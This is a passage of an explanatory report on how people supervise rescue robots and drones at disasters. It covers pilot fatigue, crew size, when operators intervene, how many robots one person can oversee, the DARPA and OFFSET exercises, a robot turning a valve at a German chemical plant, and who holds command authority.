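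These gains are participants' own ratings, and a mission specialist who feels confident will not necessarily spot a leaking valve sooner. The specialists' preferences also depended on how much command experience they had and how responsible they felt for the robot, so one arrangement may not suit everyone. A better tablet makes the specialist less dependent on the pilot for camera work, but Peschel found that the crew still needed a separate pilot whichever arrangement the specialists preferred.

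### Fatigue

The Katrina researchers also limited how long the pilot had to concentrate. They flew along one side of a building at a time, in flights of five to eight minutes, which kept the drone in sight and reduced mental fatigue. Operators of ground robots in underground searches also work in short runs, with three or four of about 20 minutes each in a shift of 12 to 14 hours. They drive for at most about 80 minutes, so much of their tiredness must come from the rest of the shift, which includes waiting on standby, carrying equipment and missing sleep.

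Measuring fatigue at a real disaster is difficult. *Water, lava, and wind* covers data collection among drone pilots at a flood, the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, and Hurricane Michael. Its lessons are about method, such as which measures are feasible in the field and whether people comply with them during an emergency. A fire service cannot use them to determine how many hours a pilot can safely work.

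A rescue service can manage pilot fatigue without an exact figure for it. Pilots who are too busy to complete a researcher's questionnaire are probably also too busy to assess their own tiredness, so changing pilots on a fixed schedule is safer than waiting for them to declare themselves unfit. The flight director can call a change earlier if the flying gets worse, but a pilot working alone has no one to notice this.

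### Can a service afford the crew?

Cooper and Goodrich, two computer scientists who studied drones for wilderness searches, point out that teams want as few people as possible running the drone so that more can search on the ground. If a team of a dozen volunteers uses a larger crew, with two extra people on the drone, it loses a sixth of its members from the ground search.

Pairs also usually use more working hours than a single operator, because few tasks take less than half the time with a second person. But a trapped person needs the search to finish quickly, however many people it takes. If the robot is the only thing that fits into a gap, a second person watching its camera feed probably helps more than another person standing outside the rubble.

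Adding a person is often easier than it seems, because rescue workers usually operate in teams of two or more, and a robot on a cable already needs someone to handle the cable. If that person can see the camera picture, they can serve as the second observer. The case for three people is strongest when a drone flies close to walls or people. One pilot may be enough for a quick look over an open field, provided the pilot can hover the drone before studying the picture.

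A service could also try to replace the second person with software or training. *I call shotgun!* (2004) tested novices with a search robot that could drive itself. They did best when they let the robot drive, gave it only occasional directions, and concentrated on the search. Matheson and colleagues suggest that extra training might make up for the lack of a partner, though they did not test this.

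The operators in Miami had the most trouble understanding where the robot was and what they were looking at. *Up from the Rubble* likewise identifies situation awareness, rather than autonomous navigation, as the main bottleneck. Self-driving relieves the operator of some work, but it does not help much with deciding whether the shape behind a chair is a person. It also adds a new decision about when to step in.

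### Experience and the moment to step in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied that decision with 27 staff and PhD students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They classed 11 as novices, 5 as experienced, and 11 as intermediates, who knew something about robotics or AI but were new to this simulator and mission.

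Each participant watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels with obstacles such as steep slopes, narrow passages and dead ends. They could intervene once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recorded run up to the moment they intervened. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

| Group | When they intervened | Area covered afterwards | Average confidence |
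|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Earliest | Not significantly different from the robot alone | 7.0 out of 10 |
| Intermediates | Later, closer to the planned failure | More than novices or the robot alone | 4.2 out of 10 |
| Experienced | Later, closer to the planned failure | More than novices or the robot alone | 6.8 out of 10 |

Novice operators reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. More experienced operators gave the robot time to free itself. One intermediate operator usually waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes got free in that time. Experienced operators also pointed the robot away from the trouble. In one tunnel, novices and intermediates directed it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

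In another tunnel, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. It made its one serious mistake near the end, when it went back along a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

The experiment has some weaknesses. It included just five experienced operators, only 19 of the 27 participants gave confidence ratings, and no one was searching for a real victim. The main analysis also appears to treat each person's four missions as if four different people had carried them out, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

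Patience helps when a mistake would waste a few minutes of exploration. But if an unconscious person is lying in the robot's path, the novice's habit of stepping in early is much better than waiting to see whether the robot recovers. An experienced operator therefore needs to judge what harm a delay could do as well as whether the robot is likely to recover.

Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. That would be useful when the robot is stuck against a wall, which its software can detect. It probably would not have helped in the tunnel where the robot retraced its route, because the robot was moving normally and had no fault to report. The operator still has to watch for such mistakes.

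### What an operator owes the rest of the team

Operators should refuse tasks they are not competent to do. They probably cannot judge their competence by how confident they feel, since novices' confidence ratings were slightly higher than the experienced group's, yet the novices did no better than a robot with no supervisor. Recent practice is a better guide. A bomb squad may go out several times a month, but a rescue team may go out only a few times a year, so a rescue operator who passed a course last spring may have driven very little since. An operator can also refuse only part of a task, for example by agreeing to drive the robot to the foot of the stairs but not up them. If nobody better is available and someone may be dying upstairs, the operator should explain what they have and have not practised, and let the commander decide whether to accept the risk.

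The operator also has to say what the robot cannot see. An all-clear applies only to the area the camera covered, and the people who receive the report usually can't tell how much that was. "Nobody in the front half of the kitchen, and I can't see behind the fridge" is more useful to them than "The kitchen is clear", because they then know where to send a dog or a second camera. The operator should report doubts as well, for example by saying "I think the grey shape is a bag, but I'm not sure."

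When the camera feed fails, the operator should stop the robot. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 2 metres in four seconds, and an operator who keeps driving is steering from memory. Once the robot has stopped, the operator can ask whether a teammate has another view. The crew needs to identify staircases, doorways and other places where stopping is unsafe before the robot reaches them. A drone has to stay in the air or land, which is another reason for having a separate pilot, who can watch the aircraft itself and bring it back without the camera feed.

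The crew also needs to agree how long to wait for a lost picture to return before trying to bring the robot back. At the World Trade Center, the screen was black for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds before the link failed completely. A limit of 30 seconds might have left the operator enough time to reverse the robot out while it could still receive commands.

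## When robots act on their own or one person supervises several

Supervised autonomy frees people from driving and lets one person look after several robots, but it also makes it easier to miss when one of them needs help. An operator steering a robot notices at once if its camera feed cuts out. If the robot is steering itself, the operator may be busy with another robot's report and not look at the blank feed for several minutes.

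### From driving to monitoring

If pushing the joystick doesn't move the camera picture, a driver knows within a second or so that something is wrong. A supervisor gives few commands and so has few chances to notice a problem this way. One supervisor interviewed for *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* had no alert for motor faults and discovered them only on checking the robot and seeing that it hadn't moved.

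Serious failures are also rare. The twelve controlled missions in that study lasted six hours in total and produced five safety events, such as a robot falling into a ditch. It is hard to stay alert for something that happens about once an hour.

Software can raise an alarm when a robot is in difficulty, but if difficulties are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a robot is in difficulty for 10 minutes out of 1,000, and the alarm sounds in 9 of those minutes and in 5% of the other 990. The supervisor gets 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, and will probably start to treat alarms as a nuisance.

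Operators can lose touch with an automated task, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) attribute it to a lack of engagement, awareness and trust, and discuss it in groups of operators who share robots. Adding a second supervisor may therefore not solve the problem, especially if each assumes the other is watching.

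A drone pilot with very little to do has plenty of spare capacity to handle an emergency but may be slow to notice it. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) reports tests of drone pilots by Oregon State University and the drone company Wing. The pilots' estimated workload never came near overload, which starts at 60 on the scale used. In one condition, it fell by almost 10 points between the first and third routine tasks.

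### Estimating how many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively at once. The usual estimate uses neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use it as a measure of the robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the person spends on the robot each time it needs attention.

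Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a search robot explores for 5 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 1 minute, the operator can help five other robots while the first one works. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 5 ÷ 1 + 1 = 6. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that this number rises when robots can work alone for longer and need shorter interactions. In this example, doubling the time a robot works alone or halving the time it takes to help it would raise fan-out to 11.

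Both times depend partly on the person. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the more experienced operators stepped in only after the robot met an obstacle. If a supervisor spends 20 seconds watching a stuck robot before each intervention, the interaction time rises to 80 seconds and fan-out falls below 5. A supervisor who doesn't trust the robot alone for 5 minutes may check it every 2 minutes, which lowers fan-out to 3 if each check takes a minute.

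Robots can wait a long time for help even when their operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help single robots needed while learning tasks with their hands. In the test-tube task, a robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of a person's time. At that rate, ten robots would keep one operator busy for 31% of the time on average. The paper did not test ten robots together, and it warns that the average does not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits. Delays can matter more in a rescue, where a robot on a burning staircase may be unable to wait for help as a robot holding a test tube usually can.

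### When several robots need help at once

Each of the six search robots needs the operator's attention for 1 minute in every 6, so the operator has no spare time and can keep up only if no two robots need attention at once.

If three robots instead need help at random times, a standard queueing calculation shows that two or more need it at once about 15% of the time, and a robot waits 23 seconds on average. With six robots, this happens 58% of the time and the average wait is 85 seconds. On average, about four of the six robots are working at any moment, compared with 2.4 of the three, so doubling the team adds fewer than two working robots.

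Even this calculation is optimistic for a disaster, where several robots often need help at once for the same reason. Thick smoke may blind all of them, or a network fault may cut them all off. If all six robots stop together and the operator deals with one a minute, the last robot waits 5 minutes for help.

A service can plan for this by replacing neglect time in the formula with the longest wait it can accept. If no robot may wait more than 2 minutes and each intervention takes 1 minute, the limit is 2 ÷ 1 + 1 = 3 robots. The limit is lower if a robot might have to wait somewhere dangerous.

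Researchers have also added waiting time to the fan-out formula. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of course slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), distinguishes the time an operator takes to solve a problem, the time a vehicle queues while the operator helps others, and the time before the operator responds to a new situation. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included waits in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Even in a highly automated system that should have needed little attention, the prediction fell by 36%. These reductions would cut a fan-out of six to about two and four, respectively. The simulated drones were identical and independent of each other, so a mixed team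 at a fire could well do worse.

The number of robots can also change during a mission, for instance when another crew hands over its robots. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones crossing a map. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when eight were added.

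Participants' workload ratings also tended to stay high after small reductions. Spotting a missing dot is much simpler than freeing a stuck robot, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could often report the missing drone. Still, handing over robots a few at a time seems sensible, because small increases seemed easy to absorb.

### Underground searches with one supervisor

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had each team in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, use a single person to supervise all its robots. The robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks, phones and warm mannequins. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within 5 metres.

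In the final, DARPA hid 40 objects and limited each team to 45 reports, so the supervisor had to check what the robots sent back. The team led by the Australian agency CSIRO had set its detectors to miss as few objects as possible, which produced many false alarms. False alarms from several robots at once could have overwhelmed the supervisor, so the team added software that tracked each object and reduced the number of reports the supervisor received. The team tied for the highest score and came second on a tie-break.

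CSIRO and Monash University tested what a supervisor contributed. In six half-hour missions, an operator could direct three or four ground robots around an outdoor course. In six matching missions, the robots explored by themselves and the operator could only confirm what the robots found.

| Result | Operator could direct the robots | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
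| Ground covered | 17,714 square metres | 15,937 square metres |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scoring | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The operators drove a robot directly for only about 2 minutes per mission. For 70% of the time, the robots were in a mode where they found their own way, but the operator could give them tasks or mark areas to search first. The operators therefore probably contributed mostly by deciding where to look, though they also freed robots from narrow spaces.

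The study had only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience on the system, and a difference of one safety event could easily be chance. The operators always directed the robots on a course before watching them explore it on their own, so having already seen the course may explain some of the faster reviews. A safety worker with an emergency stop followed every robot, which would rarely be possible in a burning building.

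The outdoor course was also easier than many disaster sites. In four earlier runs in natural caves in Queensland, the CSIRO team had found only 16 of 44 objects.

### One commander and 100 vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET, a military programme, tried much larger numbers of robots. It was intended to let small infantry units use large groups of air and ground robots in cities, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one team's final exercise, at a mock town in Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

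The swarm commander, who was in charge of the robots, wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick suitable vehicles and send them. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares this to an American football quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments.

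Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Over 12 shifts, 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were in the overload range. None were in the underload range, so boredom was probably not a problem in this exercise.

The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, when visitors were watching, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest continuous overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. A robot could be about to hit someone during such a period, even if the average for the whole exercise was low.

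A figure of just over 100 vehicles also comes from that shift. The team had 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, so far fewer than 100 real robots were moving at any one time.

The next day, equipment failures seem to have caused more work than the number of vehicles did. The mobile network kept breaking down, and the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came while the team was trying to get the system working with 30 simulated vehicles. When real drones later took off in strong wind, some crashed. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander began ordering that type of drone home about 6 minutes after starting the mission.

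On another occasion, position data arrived at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one commander said. After half a minute, a drone travelling at 5 metres per second would be 150 metres from where the display showed it.

The two commanders had helped develop the system, so they knew it far better than a fire officer would. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average for visual workload, even though the job relied heavily on sight. The robots searched for easily recognised printed tags, whereas a rescue robot has to recognise a person under dust and rubble. The commander also had help from safety spotters, people who changed batteries, and someone who relayed radio messages.

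OFFSET's other main team aimed to have one operator command more than 150 vehicles, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes. These exercises are good evidence that one trained person can send a large group of robots to work, but much weaker evidence that the same person can look after each robot when something goes wrong.

### Trusting a robot too much

A supervisor who has time to step in may still leave a robot alone because it has usually been right. The best-known early evidence of such overtrust comes from people following a robot rather than supervising one. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, people followed an evacuation robot even though it had proved unreliable. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) also cites evacuation experiments as evidence that people may do this.

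The Australian missions suggest that operators' trust in robots can also change quickly. After watching the robots explore alone, both operators trusted them more and said they would intervene less in future, though they did not always understand what the robots were doing. A trained operator might still be more careful than someone looking for an exit, who may have no better guide.

Some of this trust was justified. On an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the robots had taken control and made them roll over. But on one of the autonomous missions, an operator watched a robot walk into grass and fall, and said that moving it away might have prevented the fall. An operator who learns not to intervene on a familiar course may also hold back in a building where the robot is much less reliable. Mood can matter too. One operator felt more inclined to intervene on a day when robot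 problems had put them in a bad mood.

Better rescues may not require more trust. Dimša and colleagues simulated robots leading people to an exit. When the robots adapted their guidance to the person instead of leading continuously, they rescued more people, with no detected increase in trust. The victims were simulated, so real people may respond differently.

### Drones that launch themselves

New York City's fire department has used drones since 2017, and in 2025 the city announced plans to put them on firehouse roofs. A drone would launch automatically when an emergency call came in and reach the fire before the crew. The incident commander could study the scene while still on the way there, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *FDNY expands autonomous drone technology for emergency response in New York City*. The city's police had already launched drones autonomously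 from several precincts.

With automatic launching, one pilot could watch several drones on the way to a fire, but could properly work with only one once they arrive. Suppose a drone at a fire flies itself for 4 minutes and then needs a pilot for 10 minutes to choose views, avoid obstacles and answer the crew's questions. The fan-out formula gives 4 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.4, which is fewer than two drones per pilot.

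A remote centre could share pilots, with the next free pilot taking the next drone to arrive. This would work on an ordinary day, when calls are spread out. In a storm, ten calls may come within a few minutes, and the centre would need to hold some drones back or let them hover until a pilot is free. Battery life, which was typically 10 to 20 minutes in the OFFSET exercise, limits how long they can hover.

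### Robots that learn to plan

Some newer rescue robots learn how to search instead of following rules an engineer wrote. In one method that Dimša and colleagues tested, software learns from rewards which move to make next. If a separate check predicts that the move is unsafe, a backup controller chooses another. The researchers tested their system only in simulation, and found that avoiding collisions could keep the robot from completing the search.

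The safety check depends on the robot's map. In this system, the map initially marks unseen places as passable and free of fire, with a separate score showing that nothing yet supports this. Places the robot has seen keep their values until it sees them again. A corridor may therefore still look clear on the map after it has caught fire.

A supervisor who approves a route needs to see how old the information behind it is. The same would apply if a language model planned and explained the route, because a convincing explanation can be based on an outdated map.

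Software might also learn to support the supervisor. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that has one drone and one ground robot and records what an operator looks at, decides and does. The researchers want the system to infer what the operator is trying to achieve and offer suitable help, such as sending the drone to inspect debris. They have not yet reported results with participants, so it is too early to rely on this approach to let one person supervise more robots.

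### The case for autonomy

The best argument for letting robots act alone is that there may otherwise be no search at all. OFFSET vehicles lost contact whenever they entered buildings, so they could not have continued inside if a person had needed to approve each move. CSIRO's robots share their maps when they meet, so one can finish exploring a passage that another has left.

Autonomy can also save time. An operator can drive only one robot at a time, while robots that explore by themselves can cover several passages at once. In one pair of the Australian missions, the robots alone found all 16 objects 4 minutes sooner than the robots with an operator. Across all the missions, robots alone found 90% as many objects as robots with an operator. For a trapped person, a search that starts immediately may be better than a slightly more thorough one that has to wait for an operator.

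People also make steering errors. The Australian study cites earlier research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. A robot can react to a nearby wall without waiting for video to reach an operator and a command to come back.

These arguments are convincing for a robot exploring an empty void, where the worst likely outcome is a lost machine, but weaker where the robot could injure someone or report a room as empty. Even in the missions that robots carried out without an operator's direction, a person checked every reported object because the detectors raised so many false alarms. A rescue service can combine autonomy with human oversight by requiring a person's approval before the robot enters a place where people may be, and letting it move freely elsewhere.

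### What the supervisor must still be able to do

The supervisor needs to know which robots are still reporting and how old each position is. If a robot's last message is 40 seconds old, the display should show that age instead of presenting the robot's last position as current. It should also flag a robot that has stopped moving, so that the supervisor doesn't have to check every robot in turn.

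The supervisor must be able to stop one robot or all of them, even if the display fails. In the OFFSET wind incident, a crew member with a separate radio control could have brought drones home while the commander repaired the display. A stop command must make drones hover, land or return, since cutting the motors would drop them on anyone below.

A supervisor has to be able to take over one robot without abandoning the others. One of the Australian operators said that driving a robot directly was not a good idea with several running. Before transferring control, the supervisor should be able to pause the other robots somewhere safe or pass them to a colleague. Whoever takes over a robot needs to know where it is and what task it was carrying out.

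The supervisor also needs the authority to refuse more robots. If three are already waiting for help, adding a fourth will only lengthen the queue, even if it is ready to deploy.

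## What commanders decide and what they need to know

The incident commander decides whether to send in any robots, though a supervisor may refuse a fourth. The commander then decides what the robot is for, how much danger it may create for victims and bystanders, and who may redirect it or call it off. After the robot has surveyed the area, the commander judges what actions its findings justify and when people can follow it in.

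### Whether to send a robot

The alternatives to a robot are usually to send people, send a dog or wait. When a parking garage in New York's financial district collapsed in 2023, a secondary collapse made the city's fire department (FDNY) unwilling to risk its members or rescue dogs. Captain Michael Leo of the FDNY's robotics unit explains in Petrillo's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations* that this left the robot as the best option. Robots tend to struggle on rubble, but this one could avoid most of it by using the garage's ramps and open spaces.

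The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) says its Thermite RS3, a remote-controlled vehicle with a water cannon, is not suited to every type of fire. Petrillo reports that it went to 39 fires in about three years, mostly for defensive work on commercial buildings, where crews contain a fire from outside. Firehouse's *Robot Helps LAFD Extinguish Debris Fire in Tunnel* reports that the department also used a robot on a fire 154 feet (47 metres) inside a culvert, to keep crews away from the flames and toxic smoke.

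Before counting on a robot to search a building, the commander needs its crew to say honestly whether it can get past stairs, gaps and rubble. *Deployment of Aerial Robots after a major fire of an industrial hall* (2021) describes how debris stopped ground robots from advancing into a collapsed building in Cologne in 2009.

A robot can also delay a rescue. Firefighters have to shore up a collapsed building before they enter it, and San Bernardino County's *A New Tool for Firefighter Safety* (2026) presents the county's new robot as a way to search in the meantime. *The Best Technical Rescue Officers Don’t Micromanage* (Brown and Mondo, 2026) uses 30 minutes as an example of how long shoring a wall might take. If a robot needs 10 minutes to set up and 15 to search, it finishes before the shores are ready and delays nobody. But if the building is sound enough to enter immediately, waiting for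 the robot keeps rescuers outside for 25 minutes.

### From an order to a robot task

Firefighters can act directly on the order "search the ground floor", but a robot's crew has to turn it into a route and a list of things to look for. *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, by Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues, describes a July 2011 exercise in Dortmund in which the team planned in its control post and the mission commander passed the plan to the people in the field. The drone operator received a point to fly to and a reason, usually something the people in the control post wanted to see. A mission specialist then studied the video, and the commander told the operator what to do next.

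An operator who knows why the commander wants a view can adapt if something blocks it. For example, if the commander wants to know whether anyone is at a window and smoke covers the assigned position, the operator can fly to a clearer angle. An operator who was given only the position may stay there and miss the window.

Software that interprets orders needs the reason for an order too. Kruijff and colleagues built a ground robot that, when told to go to a car, drove to where it could look through a window. They based this on how firefighters move around an accident. This default is sensible for finding victims, but a commander checking for leaking fuel needs a view under the car.

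Nearly all the information the Dortmund teams exchanged was tied to a place, such as a victim's position under the shelves in the room at the end of a corridor. The commander needs the location with each finding because a rescue crew can't act on a report of a victim without knowing which door to use.

A robot's purpose can also grow during a mission. In May 2026 a chemical tank overheated at an aerospace company in Garden Grove, California, and more than 50,000 residents had to leave. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the county fire authority asked the Navy for help, and Navy firefighters brought a robot to help decontaminate the teams entering the danger area. The robot stayed in that area from 24 to 27 May and also did reconnaissance, air sampling and remote firefighting (Smith, 2026, *Navy Region Southwest Team Supports Civilian First Responders*).

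That flexibility was useful, but each new job brings its own risks. Rinsing a protective suit is much less dangerous than spraying water near an overheated chemical tank. Smith names the robot's operator, the robot team's leader and the person in charge of the robot's entry, but does not say who approved each new job. A commander should decide on each new job separately, even if the robot is already inside.

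### Risk to victims and bystanders

The RS3 robot can hurt the people it is meant to help. It weighs about 1.6 tonnes, pumps up to 9,500 litres of water a minute and has a blade that can push vehicles aside. LAFD captain Richard Diede told Petrillo that it can also search for victims, because its thermal camera will pick them up. But the camera may not pick up someone under debris, and the blade could crush them. If anyone may still be inside, the commander should probably not allow the blade to be used until the crew knows where they are.

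Small search robots are less dangerous in this way, though one may still set off a disaster by touching something unstable. The task force that sent a robot into the German chemical plant in November 2024 had to accept that risk.

### The chemical-plant mission

Two weeks after the fire at the plant, a damaged reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The plant stopped production, and people had to stay about 200 metres away. Filling the reactor with an inert gas would reduce the danger, but that required opening a valve beside it. Lichtenfeld and colleagues explain that turning the valve could itself have caused an explosion, because sensitive condensate might have formed inside the reactor.

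The robotics group at the Technical University of Darmstadt received a request for help and called on its partners. The German Rescue Robotics Center advised, planned and coordinated. Regional emergency services led the task force and provided drones and logistical support. The local fire department and the plant's fire brigade managed safety on site, and the Darmstadt researchers adapted and drove the ground robot.

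On the morning of the mission, the task force and the company's crisis managers met and settled the plan. The robot had to reach the upper floor, find and confirm the reactor and valve, and turn the valve by at least 45 degrees, while a drone gave its operators a second view. The plan reduced the goal of making the reactor safe to a movement that a robot arm could make and a camera could check.

The task force chose to go ahead knowing that the floor might partly collapse, that the air might contain hydrochloric acid, and that a knock from the robot could set off the gas. The 200-metre safety distance made this choice much easier to defend, because an explosion would have destroyed the building but probably killed nobody, provided that the distance was enough and everyone was outside the radius. The operators worked from a raised position outside this radius, and two radio repeaters on nearby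 roofs carried their signal.

Someone may have had to go much closer beforehand to carry the robot upstairs. The staircase was so narrow that the robot would have struggled to drive up it, and Lichtenfeld and colleagues write that they chose this model partly because people could carry it up. Yet they also write that they couldn't set up a Wi-Fi network, partly because nobody could enter the building, and they don't say how the robot got upstairs. If people carried it, that was probably the most dangerous part of the mission, and the commander who approved it needed to weigh that risk separately from the robot's own run.

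#### Rehearsal and equipment

The robot's crew practised on a similar valve in another building. The real valve was 1.5 metres above the floor, and they expected to work from about 1 metre away. The robot could reach that far by raising itself on its flippers, but then it might tip over. The plant's locksmiths therefore made an extension for its arm with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop allowed the operators to be slightly off, whereas a rigid gripper would have had to follow the lever's path exactly. They marked the tool with yellow tape so they could see it in the dark, and fixed it firmly to the gripper because dropping it might have set off the reactor.

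A rehearsal like this gives a commander better evidence than the crew's opinion. Before it, nobody knew whether the robot could turn the valve without tipping. But the rehearsal tested only reach, so it could not show how the robot would cope with the debris, darkness and weak radio signal on the way to the valve.

The robot went in without the researchers' sensor module, so it lacked their mapping and driving aids. The corrosive air and the distance left the researchers little choice, but a commander who had seen the full system at a demonstration would have needed to be told what was missing.

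#### The run

During the 10-minute approach, the operators drove the robot around debris and metal hanging from the ceiling, using its lights and an extra torch on its arm. They knew the robot but not the plant, and opening the wrong valve could have been disastrous, so they relied on a member of the crisis team to identify the reactor and valve.

The indoor drone was meant to provide a second view, but its radio signal could not get through the building, so its crew aborted the flight. They sent another drone to look at a flowmeter from outside instead, and its picture confirmed that the inert gas was flowing. This was better evidence of success than the robot's camera could offer, because an open valve would not have made the reactor safe if a pipe further along had been blocked.

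#### Who decided what

| Decision | Who made it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a robot | Not named | Whether the company or a public authority asked |
| Accept the risk and go ahead | The task force | Whether the company or a fire officer could have overruled it |
| Set the plan | The task force and the company's crisis managers | Who had the final say if they disagreed |
| Prepare and drive the ground robot | The Darmstadt researchers | Who gave the order to turn the valve |
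| Identify the reactor and valve | A member of the plant's crisis team, with the operators | Whether this person could stop the robot |
| Fly the drones | Regional emergency services in one passage, local firefighters in another | Which of them was in charge of the flights |
| Abort the indoor flight and carry on without it | Not named | Whether anyone had decided beforehand that the second view was optional |

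These gaps are understandable in a short engineering paper, and the people on site may have known the answers. The mission succeeded, so the gaps caused no visible harm. But if the lever had stuck after 20 degrees, pulling harder might have freed it or set off the condensate. The operators could best judge the force, the plant's staff knew the chemistry, and the task force's leader had accepted the original risk. Someone needed the authority to decide within a minute or so, and everyone else needed to know who that was.

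The loss of the indoor drone raises a similar problem. The planners had wanted a second view because of poor visibility and debris, and both hazards remained when the drone turned back. Continuing without it was probably reasonable, since the rehearsal had gone well and the reactor was still dangerous. A commander can make such decisions easier by settling in advance which failures end the mission and which only slow it.

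### When researchers operate their own robot

University teams have often served as emergency crews. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) reports 35 documented deployments of disaster robots worldwide. The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue took part in 15 of them and formally analysed nine others. Much of what is known about these missions therefore comes from one research centre, and a fire service with an ordinary crew may not get the same results.

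The Darmstadt group also had experience with this work. TU Darmstadt's *D2- Telemax helps after big fire* (2022) reports that the group's robot had helped investigate the cause of a major fire in Essen. The group belongs to a standing task force of national, regional and municipal authorities, so the authorities already knew the researchers.

People who built or modified a robot know its weak points and can change it on the spot. At the plant, for example, they could judge what the robot would lose without its sensor module. A fire crew with a sealed commercial robot would have had fewer parts it could remove, and might have known less about how to extend the robot's arm.

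Unlike fire officers, researchers also need data, publications and proof that their work is useful. About a year after the mission, a team returned to the plant to photograph and scan the damaged building for further research. There is nothing wrong with that, but a researcher might be tempted to try new software during an emergency, when a fire service operator would choose the familiar option. Lichtenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that research software cannot guarantee reliable operation, and in this case the team left it behind.

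The same people later wrote the account of the mission. Three of the four named authors belong to the group that drove the robot, and the fourth works for the centre that helped plan the mission. They describe the equipment's failings frankly but write little about command. An emergency service that borrows researchers should keep its own record of who approved what.

The emergency service should also put one of its officers in charge of the robotics experts. Otherwise a researcher at the controls may not know whose order to follow when a plant manager and a fire officer disagree. In the chemical-plant mission, regional emergency services led the task force. This was a good arrangement in principle, but it works only if the leader understands the experts' proposals well enough to reject them when necessary.

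### The technical officer as translator

Most commanders have little chance to learn about robots on the job. The FDNY introduced two robot dogs in 2022. In February 2026, ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* reported that the department had used them at only one emergency, the garage collapse.

Fire services have long had this problem with other specialists. Brown, an FDNY lieutenant, and Mondo, who works for New York State's fire prevention office, write about technical rescue, which covers jobs such as collapses and rope rescues. They warn that the incident commander may know little or nothing about what the specialist team is about to do. The team's officer has to explain the plan without jargon, including why it is needed and how long it will take.

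The advice is based on experience and does not mention robots, but it applies easily to them. If an operator reports that the mesh has dropped out past the second node and the lidar is returning noise, the officer can tell the commander, "The robot can't get beyond the first landing, and the smoke is too thick for it to map. It hasn't seen the two back bedrooms. We need 15 minutes to extend the signal." The commander can use that to decide whether to wait.

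Brown and Mondo stress that "five more minutes" often turns into 30, so an officer who expects to need 30 should say so. They suggest meeting the commander face to face as often as every 10 minutes and admitting delays. Robot crews need this advice at least as much as rope teams, because a commander cannot see a software fault the way they can see a half-built shore.

The officer also has to let the specialists do their own jobs. Brown and Mondo argue that leading a team while hanging from a rope is next to impossible, and the same is probably true of leading one while operating the robot. The FDNY's robotics team separates these roles. Its officer interprets the incoming data and reports to the incident commander, while an operator controls the machine, an assistant watches for hazards and a data specialist manages the feeds (McNabb, 2026, *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public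 Safety Operations*).

Live video can bypass the officer. Leo's *FDNY*, an account of the department's drone programme, describes a unit that sends pictures to a tablet for the incident commander and to chiefs at headquarters. This saves a long verbal description, but a commander without training may misread the pictures, and several senior people can see enough to want to give orders. Kruijff and colleagues found that loosely defined roles did little harm when stress was low. Under pressure, people received orders from several others, the radio was overloaded, and each person's view of the situation became more local. It is better for everyone to see the video but only one person to direct the robot.

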